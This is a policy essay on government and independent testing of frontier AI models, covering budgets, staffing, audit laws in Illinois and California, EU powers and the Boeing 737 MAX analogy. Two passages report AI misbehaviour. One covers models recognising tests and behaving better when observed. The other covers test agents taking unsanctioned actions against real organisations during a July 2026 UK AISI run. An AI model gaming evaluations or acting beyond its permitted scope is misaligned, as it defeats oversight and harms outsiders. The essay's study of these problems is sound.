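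The request came from Cairncross's office. The American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1, but said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The Astra test is compatible with the policy the official described if the Americans had tested the model first.

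Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report, according to the Greek news site Enikos. It probably acted on the White House's request, but nobody has said publicly when the company received it.

A short American head start is defensible, because Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards and a government may want to repair its own networks before more people get such a model. But CAISI has stopped publishing most of its results. If UK AISI has to wait for a secret American review with no known deadline, the White House can delay the only government report the public is likely to see.

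The request did not end British access. UK AISI's December report covered its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It is not public whether American testers had finished with that model first.

### The case for political direction

Elected leaders answer for national security and voters can remove them, whereas CAISI's director is not elected. If the president thinks attacks on hospitals are the most urgent threat, he is entitled to have CAISI work on that first. He is also entitled to restrict a model that did well in testing, for diplomatic reasons or because of intelligence the testers haven't seen.

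Closeness to the president can also bring money and attention, an argument some people made to the Associated Press in favour of the new reporting line. The argument has some support. Kratsios, one of the two officials the staff would report to, told a House committee in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A small agency several levels down in the Commerce Department also has few ways to make a defence secretary listen to it.

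These are good arguments for letting politicians choose priorities and decide how to respond to a result, but they don't justify letting politicians decide what the result was. If a model took over a practice network in three of ten attempts, that is the result regardless of who won the last election. A president who wants to allow the model anyway can argue that its benefits outweigh the danger, and voters can judge that argument.

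Political leaders could influence results by setting priorities, for example by ordering 20 tests of one company's models and five of another's. They should be free to choose which threats CAISI tests for, but CAISI should then give every comparable model the same tests. If a specific warning means one company needs extra tests, CAISI should say so in its report.

### What could protect the tester

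CAISI has no founding statute, so the administration was able to rename it twice and change its mission without asking Congress. A statute could define its purpose and require it to treat companies equally and to publish. A later Congress could still change the law, but it would have to do so in public.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored H.R. 9363, a bill to put CAISI into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to FedScoop. It then needed approval from the full House and the Senate. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The Gottheimer and Lawler bill would make testing mandatory but give the reviews to the NSA, so it would not put CAISI into law.

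A fixed term of, say, five years would let a director serve under more than one president, but it would not by itself stop a dismissal like Burns's. Congress would also have to require the president to have a good reason, and the Supreme Court struck down that kind of protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020. The protection might survive for CAISI's director, whose job is much less powerful, but Congress couldn't rely on that. A duty to give Congress written reasons for a dismissal would protect the director less but be easier to defend in court.

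The Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, could compare a published report with the testers' draft and tell Congress about unexplained changes. This would discourage crude interference, though the inspector general would usually catch it only after the damage was done. The inspector general would also miss a lot if the three officials move, because the White House offices they would join have no inspector general. The president could also dismiss the inspector general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

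Congress can ask its own questions, but it has had little success so far. Members began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing, and the reports were still missing in November. A law requiring CAISI to send its findings to both parties' committee leaders by a fixed date would work better than occasional letters, since a missing report would be obvious. The British Parliament has had difficulty too. Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that UK AISI had taken almost two months to answer his committee's request for a meeting.

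The Congress that meets in January may press harder. Engadget predicts that its new Democratic majorities will investigate the AI companies. An inquiry into the testers would be at least as useful. Burns and Fall could testify under oath about why they left, and a committee could demand the messages between CAISI and the White House. That would replace many anonymous accounts with evidence people could check.

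Having several testers helps only if they answer to different people. Suppose each of three testers has a 30% chance of suppressing a particular finding. If they decide independently, all three will suppress it less than 3% of the time. If all three obey the same president, the chance that they all suppress it is still 30%. CAISI and the NSA both answer to the president, so they are a weak check on each other, at least where the White House has a strong preference.

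UK AISI is a better check because it answers to a different government, but it has little legal protection. An MP asked Kyle in July 2025 whether he planned to give it statutory powers. A junior minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point where people use them. Without a right of access, UK AISI can't insist on seeing a model that Washington has asked a company to hold back. The EU AI Office has legal powers over companies that offer models in Europe, so an American president would have more difficulty excluding it.

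Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an independent, industry-led body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to NDTV. A president would have less control over its staff than over CAISI's, but AI companies would have more, so it would need even stronger protection against capture.

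## The money, staff, computing power and time that testing needs

Legal protection does little for a tester with too few people to run its tests. In November 2026 the Associated Press put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Earlier that year, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Both ratios are about right, and they differ because they include different funds.

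### Budgets, staff and output

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. It also has a $10 million loan, split over two years, from a federal fund for modernising government technology. Transformer adds half the loan to reach a total of about $15 million for 2026. Neither figure seems to include the experts and equipment that other agencies lend through the TRAINS Taskforce.

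The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds UK AISI. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £66 million in the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. At $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times CAISI's regular budget. The £66 million is about $88 million, or almost six times CAISI's $15 million budget with the American loan included. The Associated Press therefore probably used the £60 million figure and left out the loan, while Transformer probably used the £66 million figure and included it.

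It is unclear how much of the British money pays for testing. UK AISI also offers more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers, which may come out of the same budget. The budget is shrinking. DSIT says the £60 million is enough to "maintain current operations", but with 2% annual inflation it would buy about 16% less in 2029–30 than £66 million bought in 2025–26.

By July 2026, UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models (DSIT, 2026). Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people at most. CAISI's staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, and Transformer rates them among the strongest technical teams in Washington.

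The EU AI Office has more staff than either, but most do other work, such as promoting AI research and drafting guidance. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Only a little over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

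| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | £60 million from 2026–27 | Unknown |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff | More than 140, with over 40 in the safety unit |
| Computing | Equipment from other agencies; total unknown | Priority access to public machines worth over £1.5 billion | Unknown |
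| Testing so far | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models by July 2026 | Unknown |
| Published results in 2026 | Mostly stopped in June | Regular reports | Unknown |

The two testing totals are hard to compare because CAISI may have evaluated one model several times. Published output is also a poor measure of CAISI's work, since officials told it to stop publishing. Developers' reports are more informative. According to Transformer, the documents OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 and those Anthropic released with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, and it found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

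### Pay, hiring and clearances

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. Civil service pay rules prevent most agencies from matching an AI laboratory's pay, and no agency can offer shares.

Higher salaries also use up a fixed budget faster. Suppose a tester costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and office space. CAISI's $10 million would then pay for 33 people, with nothing left for computing. If attracting good candidates raised the cost to $450,000 each, it could afford 22. A team that small can't easily spare its managers, yet the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a Reuters summary of an article in The Information.

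Europe's problem has been slow hiring. The AI Office wanted a lead scientific adviser to guide its work on general-purpose models. It received dozens of applications by the December 2024 deadline but had hired nobody by the following May (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the safety unit had no head either. The office then had about 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, so it was probably still short of its target of about 160 when Virkkunen put its staff at 140 in 2026.

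Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand a model's source code and fine a company that refuses. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) warned that the office had too few staff to use these powers. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the office's safety unit, although the regulation and compliance unit probably does some of this work too.

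Governments can hire AI researchers quickly. When Ian Hogarth began leading the British effort in June 2023, the department had one AI researcher. Less than a year later, UK AISI had more than 30. It had the prime minister's backing and recruited well-known researchers early, which probably made it easier to attract others.

Security clearances add another delay, because investigators have to check a recruit's finances, foreign contacts and past before the recruit can see classified material. Someone who joins for two years and waits six months for a clearance can't do classified work for a quarter of the appointment. The same wait would take up a smaller share of a longer appointment, but fewer people from industry would accept one.

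### How many testers would be enough?

The number of people a government needs depends on how many reviews it runs at once. Suppose that five developers each submit six models a year and that each review takes 30 days, the longest period of early government access in Trump's order. Those 30 reviews take 900 days in total, so an average of about 2.47 are under way at any time. If each review covers five kinds of risk, with four people on each, it occupies 20 people, and all the reviews together occupy about 49 people on average.

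These inputs are illustrative, and the answer changes a great deal with them. Using five kinds of risk is close to the approach of the European Commission, whose list of systemic risks, as quoted in Fortune (2026), includes weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

| Illustrative case | Models a year | Days per review | Kinds of risk | Staff per risk | People reviewing, on average |
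|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 30 | 5 | 4 | 49 |
| Cyber only | 30 | 30 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Narrower review, smaller teams | 30 | 30 | 3 | 3 | 22 |
| Longer reviews | 30 | 60 | 5 | 4 | 99 |
| Eight developers with ten models each | 80 | 30 | 5 | 4 | 132 |

Busy periods require more staff than the average suggests. If models arrive at random and each review starts as soon as its model arrives, four or more reviews will overlap nearly a quarter of the time in the starting case. Four simultaneous reviews need 80 people. A government that employs only 49 would have to delay some reviews or do them less thoroughly.

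Testers also need time to build new tests. If they spend half their time on that, the starting case requires about 99 people, roughly the size of UK AISI's technical staff. UK AISI tested only a little more than a dozen models a year between early 2024 and early 2026, but it also does a lot of research that isn't tied to any one release, so the comparison doesn't show that its staff are slow.

A testing agency with 30 staff, 15 of them working on reviews, could complete about nine full reviews a year, each lasting around 40 days. If it tested only for cyber risks, the same 15 people could review all 30 models on time. A small agency therefore has a practical reason to concentrate on hacking, whatever its political leaders prefer.

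### The cost of long runs

Computing is still cheap compared with staff. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a test run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, ten attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost less than $10,000 per model.

The computing power needed rises quickly when testers look for the limit of a model's ability. UK AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. In its example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds roughly 5.4 percentage points. To gain the next 5.4 points, testers would have to double the budget again, to 100 million tokens per attempt.

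Longer tasks also use more tokens. According to UK AISI, an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. At the price UK AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6, a billion tokens would cost about $850. At a billion tokens per attempt, ten attempts at each of 50 tasks would cost $425,000. Testing 30 models a year this way would cost nearly $13 million, more than CAISI's regular budget.

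Testing may cost less if token prices fall or a developer lets the government use its model free of charge. A tester that accepts free use, however, would depend on the company for computing as well as for access. Open-weight models avoid that problem, but the tester has to run them on its own machines, which makes Britain's priority access to public supercomputers an advantage.

Building the tests takes far more labour than running them. UK AISI spent five months on the practice network "Zero Energy", but GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on it cost about $2,000 at the median price. Testers also need systems that run untrusted code safely and record every request to a model. UK AISI has published a guide to its systems so other testers can reuse them.

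Classified tests cost more because the staff need secure rooms and computers cut off from ordinary networks. OpenAI's request that CAISI get access to classified computers suggests that CAISI doesn't have enough of them. The developer also has to trust the government with a copy of the model or build a secure connection to it. A team of ten needs much of the same equipment as a team of 100, so a small agency pays more per person.

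### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

A test stops measuring improvement when models pass almost all of it. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. This requires tasks on which the model often fails. METR has too few very long tasks, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

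UK AISI has the same difficulty with its longest cybersecurity tasks. It expected Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, with no token limit, to succeed so often that it could no longer calculate a time horizon, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Replacing the tests is expensive because models improve quickly. METR found that the length of the software tasks models can complete had been doubling about every 4.2 months. If that continued for two years, a task length of 16 hours would grow to about 840 hours, or five months of full-time work. To measure how long such a task takes a person, METR would have to pay a skilled programmer for five months, and timing only one person would give an unreliable estimate. Progress could slow before then, but a tester that waits to see whether it does may not have a useful test when it needs one.

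Another problem is that a model may behave better when it recognises a government test than it would at work in a company. UK AISI tried to hide its identity, but the agent in the sealed environment still identified the institute and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always follows its instructions in those. Testers would see it misbehave in only 2% of runs. Running the test ten times as often would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, since a model that treats a test as a game might attempt something it would refuse to do in a real task.

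A model's ability to detect a test distorts the results less when the test measures what the model can do, because a model that takes over a network has the skill even if it detected the test. Realistic documents, ordinary network traffic and believable employees would make a test harder to detect, but people have to create and keep changing them.

### What containment adds to the cost

Making a test environment realistic can also make it dangerous. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a routine comparison of two practice networks and left internet access open so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, the agents acted against real people and organisations.

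The risk depended heavily on the model. UK AISI found unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about 21%, and in one of its 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 3%. It acknowledged that open internet access had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models and that it had been too slow to reconsider.

Its own mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the security team noticed it only on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. The team then stopped all the runs within an hour.

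UK AISI is adding finer controls on internet access, live monitoring and checks that agents can solve each task as intended. It has also been auditing older tests for similar behaviour. In October it reported that some of the security work was unfinished. It hasn't published the cost of these changes, but they take engineers away from building tests.

Containment is hardest on small testers because live monitoring takes a fixed number of staff. Keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four full-time staff, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. Five people are 5% of a technical staff of 100 but 17% of a staff of 30. Software can do much of the monitoring, but someone still has to respond to its alarms. A tester that can't staff this should keep its agents off the internet and accept a less realistic test.

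### Ways to do more with less

H.R. 9363, the bill that would establish CAISI in law, would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. At $300,000 per person, the 99 people in the starting case would cost about $30 million before any spending on computing or secure rooms. Twenty million dollars is therefore too little to review every model fully, but $100 million would leave plenty for equipment and harder tests.

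FedScoop reports that Obernolte withdrew an amendment for $100 million because nobody could say exactly what CAISI needed. Transformer reports that a House rule limited the bill to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that this amount would let CAISI do its current work "maybe a little bit better". Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

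Special pay for a small group of experts would be a good early use of new money. Paying 30 testers an extra $150,000 each would cost $4.5 million a year, which is nearly half of CAISI's present budget but less than a quarter of $20 million. Kratsios prefers short "tours of duty", which bring in people who would never make a career in government. But slow security clearances can use up much of a short tour, and testers who will soon leave are open to influence from their next employer. Scientists on loan from the Energy Department's laboratories would avoid much of the delay, since many already have clearances.

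Governments can also share tests. UK AISI shares Inspect, its evaluation software, for free and worked with CAISI on Kimi K3. UK AISI also belongs to an international network for AI measurement whose members include the EU, the United States, Japan and South Korea. If two governments evenly split the work in the starting case, each would need about 25 reviewers on average instead of 49. They would also share errors. A faulty router like the one in "Zero Energy" could distort results in several countries at once, so a second team should check any test before others adopt it. Sharing also requires trust, which the White House weakened when it asked companies to hold models back from Britain.

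Automation can reduce the number of runs. UK AISI's optstop program stops testing once the estimated result is precise enough or no longer changing. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that, in trials on public benchmarks, the program cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without changing the scores. Those benchmarks consisted mostly of short questions. The reduction depends on how many runs the testers had planned, and it would probably be smaller for long cyber tests, where testers often plan only ten attempts.

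Stopping a test early is risky when the model rarely succeeds. A model that succeeds once in 50 attempts has about an 82% chance of failing ten times in a row, and a tester who stopped there would miss the ability. optstop therefore prompts the tester for more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Software can also scan the records of agents' work, but it may miss behaviour its designers didn't expect. After the July incident, UK AISI used both automated scanning and expert review.

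An agency that can't review every model could review a few thoroughly. If it can manage nine of the 30, it might choose them at random and announce each choice only when the model arrives. A developer with six models a year would then have about a 91% chance of at least one full review, so it couldn't safely reserve its careful work for the model it expected the government to test. The agency should still examine any model with a clear jump in ability, because random selection could miss the most dangerous one.

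A small tester is best at proving that a model can do something, because one clean success is enough. Ten attempts on a network like "Zero Energy" cost about $1,700. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a skill a model shows in one setting may not carry over to another.

Showing that a model can't do it is much harder. After ten failures and no successes, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures with no successes and costs roughly $50,000 for one network. The result would still be weak evidence of how the model would perform on a different network or with a better method of attack.

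A small agency can also repeat a sample of a developer's own tests, and it can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. In Europe, the AI Office can make developers do more of the work by demanding their test records. Christoph suggested that it send such requests to every company that signed the code of practice, though its staff would still have to read the replies. A small agency should publish a list of the models and risks it did not test, so that nobody mistakes gaps caused by a staff shortage for clean results.

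## Ways to divide the work between government and independent auditors

A government that can't test every model for every danger can leave part of the work to others. Britain relies on UK AISI, which tests with developers' consent. The EU AI Office can demand access by law. Illinois will require large developers to hire private auditors, while California will regulate auditors but not require anyone to hire one. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to check the work of the US security agencies. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

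| Arrangement | Who tests | Who pays | Who can compel access | Who sees the results | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Government staff | Taxpayers | Nobody | The developer, officials and often the public | Warnings; the developer decides |
| EU AI Office | The developer, then the office or its experts | Each pays for its own tests | The European Commission | The developer and the Commission | Orders to fix, restrict or recall the model; fines |
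| State audit laws | Private auditors, who mostly examine procedures | The developer | The auditor in Illinois; nobody in California | A redacted report is public in Illinois; the developer gets the report in California | Possible penalties in Illinois; possible use in a lawsuit in California |
| Research centres | Centres that work for federal agencies | Mainly the Defense Department | Nobody, while the US review is voluntary | Probably only cleared officials | Agencies decide whether the model is "covered" |
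| Invited evaluators | Private evaluators | Usually the developer | Nobody | Depends on the contract | The developer decides |

### What Europe can compel

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents that a developer of a general-purpose model has to keep, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission's AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model. It can ask for access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or for the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

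The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, although models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €50 billion in sales could owe €1.5 billion for refusing access, so the office has much less reason than UK AISI to soften a finding to get access to the next model.

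The procedure is slow, though. The office has to consult a board of national representatives before it tests a model, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. The Fable 5 dispute lasted 18 days, and the office seems unlikely to get from a first letter to a finished test in that time.

Oversight under the Act may also start late, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company is still using for research and development before putting them on the market. UK AISI, which has no legal powers, has often seen models earlier than the office can require. A company could also keep a model out of Europe, which would protect European customers from a bad product but would not protect European networks from a hacker using the model in another country.

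The office has had these powers for only a few months, too short a time to judge whether it would use the strongest of them. Articles 91 to 93 don't require it to publish what it finds.

### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with the backing of AI companies, according to Governing (2026). Its audit requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

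The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these companies, from 1 January 2028, to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they have complied. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from requiring companies to document their procedures to requiring them to show that the procedures work.

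The auditor gets access to everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company has published. But the company can forbid the auditor from taking notes or making copies, and can require it to work on company premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

State officials also get the redacted copy. If they ask for the report itself, the law still lets the company make the same redactions. A separate clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, but the law gives officials no clear right to them. The officials who enforce the law may therefore know only what the company publishes on its website.

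The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework and doesn't have to test the model. If a framework called for testing each model's hacking ability with 2 million tokens per attempt, a company that did so would pass the audit, even though no model has finished UK AISI's network "The Last Ones" on a budget below 30 million tokens. But the law requires the framework to describe how the company uses national and international standards. If a government tester published a good standard for token budgets, an Illinois auditor could at least ask how the company had used it.

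Illinois counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack on a hospital's network could therefore meet the definition if an agent carries it out alone, but might not if a criminal directs the model step by step.

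A bad audit doesn't stop a release. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens can't sue under the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A fine that size would matter little to the largest companies, so most of the pressure has to come from publication.

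The Illinois law lets a developer follow an equivalent federal regime instead of parts of the state law. Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois, unlike California and New York, accepts a federal regime only if it requires independent audits. This would prevent a federal regime without such audits from replacing the state's, unless Congress overrode the Illinois law directly.

### California's two laws

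California took a more cautious approach in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a class of auditors called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must decide how auditors can gain and lose this status and what expertise and independence they need. The law states that no developer has to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

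A developer might still hire an independent auditor to help defend itself in court, but CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators weakened this benefit as they revised the AI bill. The first version gave the developer of a certified model a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The next version presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case.

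The change was probably for the better, though it removed much of developers' reason to buy an audit. A certificate that blocks lawsuits protects a developer equally whether the auditor was strict or lenient, so developers would have looked for lenient auditors. If a court can consider the quality of the audit, they have some reason to want a good one.

An earlier version would also have had a state commission write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the final law, auditors propose their own tests and methods when they apply. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know a lot about testing, but they will also help choose the criteria for their employers' auditors.

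The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors' conduct. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws must register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not assess systems they helped to build, or assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the same company in the previous 12 months. They must also describe what they couldn't examine, which should make it harder to pass off a narrow audit as a thorough one.

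Under AB 1405, the auditor's report goes to the company, and no one has to publish it. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, but outsiders who never see the audit report will rarely know of any. Legislators also dropped a rule that would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the audited company. Auditors may not negotiate for a job there during the audit, but they could seek one as soon as it ends.

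### When the company picks its own auditor

Both states let the company choose and pay its auditor. Both also forbid it to make the fee depend on the result, but the company can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from one developer and has a 90% chance of being rehired after a clean report, but only 50% after a harsh one. The harsh report then costs the auditor $800,000 in expected fees for the next year alone. UK AISI has a similar incentive to be lenient because it relies on developers to voluntarily give it access to future models.

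Letting developers choose their auditors makes undeserved clean reports more likely even if every auditor is honest, because auditors differ in strictness. Suppose a developer deserves a bad report, and each of five auditors independently has a 20% chance of judging its practices acceptable. If a regulator assigns one of them, the developer has a 20% chance of a clean report. If the developer can learn all five auditors' views beforehand and hire the most favourable, its chance rises to about 67%.

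The best evidence on how to fix this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

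The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Chimney smoke is also easier to measure twice than the quality of a laboratory's safety procedures. But a second team can repeat a model test fairly easily, and a small government tester could help most by doing that. If CAISI reran even one test in 20, an auditor who invented or softened results would run a real risk of getting caught.

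Illinois and California have adopted the easier rules, on financial interests and contingent fees, but not those on assigning auditors, pooling fees or repeating tests. Random assignment has a drawback in AI because few firms can do the work, and a firm that is good at cybersecurity may be bad at biology. A state could let a developer reject one or two assigned auditors with written reasons, which would prevent bad matches without letting the developer choose its own auditor. The state could also appoint auditors for three years and forbid the developer to dismiss them without the state's agreement.

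*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes a more ambitious kind of audit. Auditors would use deep, secure access to non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims and to assess their systems and practices against standards. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, which a test of the product on sale would miss. They would also cover harms from ordinary use, such as addiction to AI.

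Their proposal includes four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should still work if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could learn from the level how thorough the audit was, which they can't learn from the word "audited" alone. The levels wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because a developer could still pick the most lenient firm at any level. They would therefore work best together with rules on who chooses the auditor.

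### Research centres as assessors

Under Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, developers would pay nothing. She wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research and development centres, which outside institutions run to do long-term technical work for government agencies. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE.

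These centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Liu acknowledges that another assessor takes time and resources but thinks the existing contracts make this manageable. She is probably right about the buildings and clearances, which would take CAISI years to acquire. It is less certain that the centres have enough people who can test frontier models, since they compete for staff with the companies that build them.

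The agencies would keep the final decision. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services after an outside assessor examines them. The cloud company usually hires that assessor, so Liu's proposal would be more independent of industry than FedRAMP is.

This arrangement would be less independent of politicians, because a centre that depends on Defense Department contracts has a reason not to embarrass the department, and officials who dislike an assessment can keep it classified. The centres could still catch honest mistakes, such as a badly chosen threshold, which was Liu's main worry about letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. They would have no power to make a developer submit a model.

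### Evaluators whom the developer invites

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

An evaluator embedded in the company could in principle watch training, read the safety team's objections and notice when managers overrule them. No outside tester sees these things. UK AISI, for example, gets a checkpoint and a few weeks to test it. Embedded access would be valuable because several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during companies' own training and testing, before any release.

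The company decides how much access to give an outside evaluator and for how long. Some invited evaluators don't depend on developers' money. METR, for instance, has declined payment for its evaluations, but it still needs an invitation. The companies' promises to evaluators would be more credible if they published the contracts, especially the clauses on who may publish findings and how either side can end the arrangement.

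Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to NDTV Profit. The accord covers companies that have made no promise about embedded evaluators, but it is a weaker commitment. Nobody can enforce it, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press. An auditor who reports to a board committee might improve a company a good deal without the public learning anything.

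Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. One possible role is to check those evaluators. American aviation shows what can happen when the government delegates work and then can't check it.

### What Boeing's inspectors were for

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new type of airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing paid the employees who checked parts of the 737 MAX for the FAA. The FAA had sensible reasons to delegate, because Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than most officials did and the agency could never have hired enough people to replace them.

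The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically based on a reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail's control surface at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

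The House Transportation Committee's final report on the 737 MAX (2020) describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the kind of fault MCAS could cause, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the employees in this role who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

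Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the employees who act for it, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with them and must disclose safety-critical information about their systems. These reforms suggest that when private auditors examine AI models, the government should still have a say in who the auditors are, communicate with them directly, and receive prompt notice when a developer changes something important after the test.

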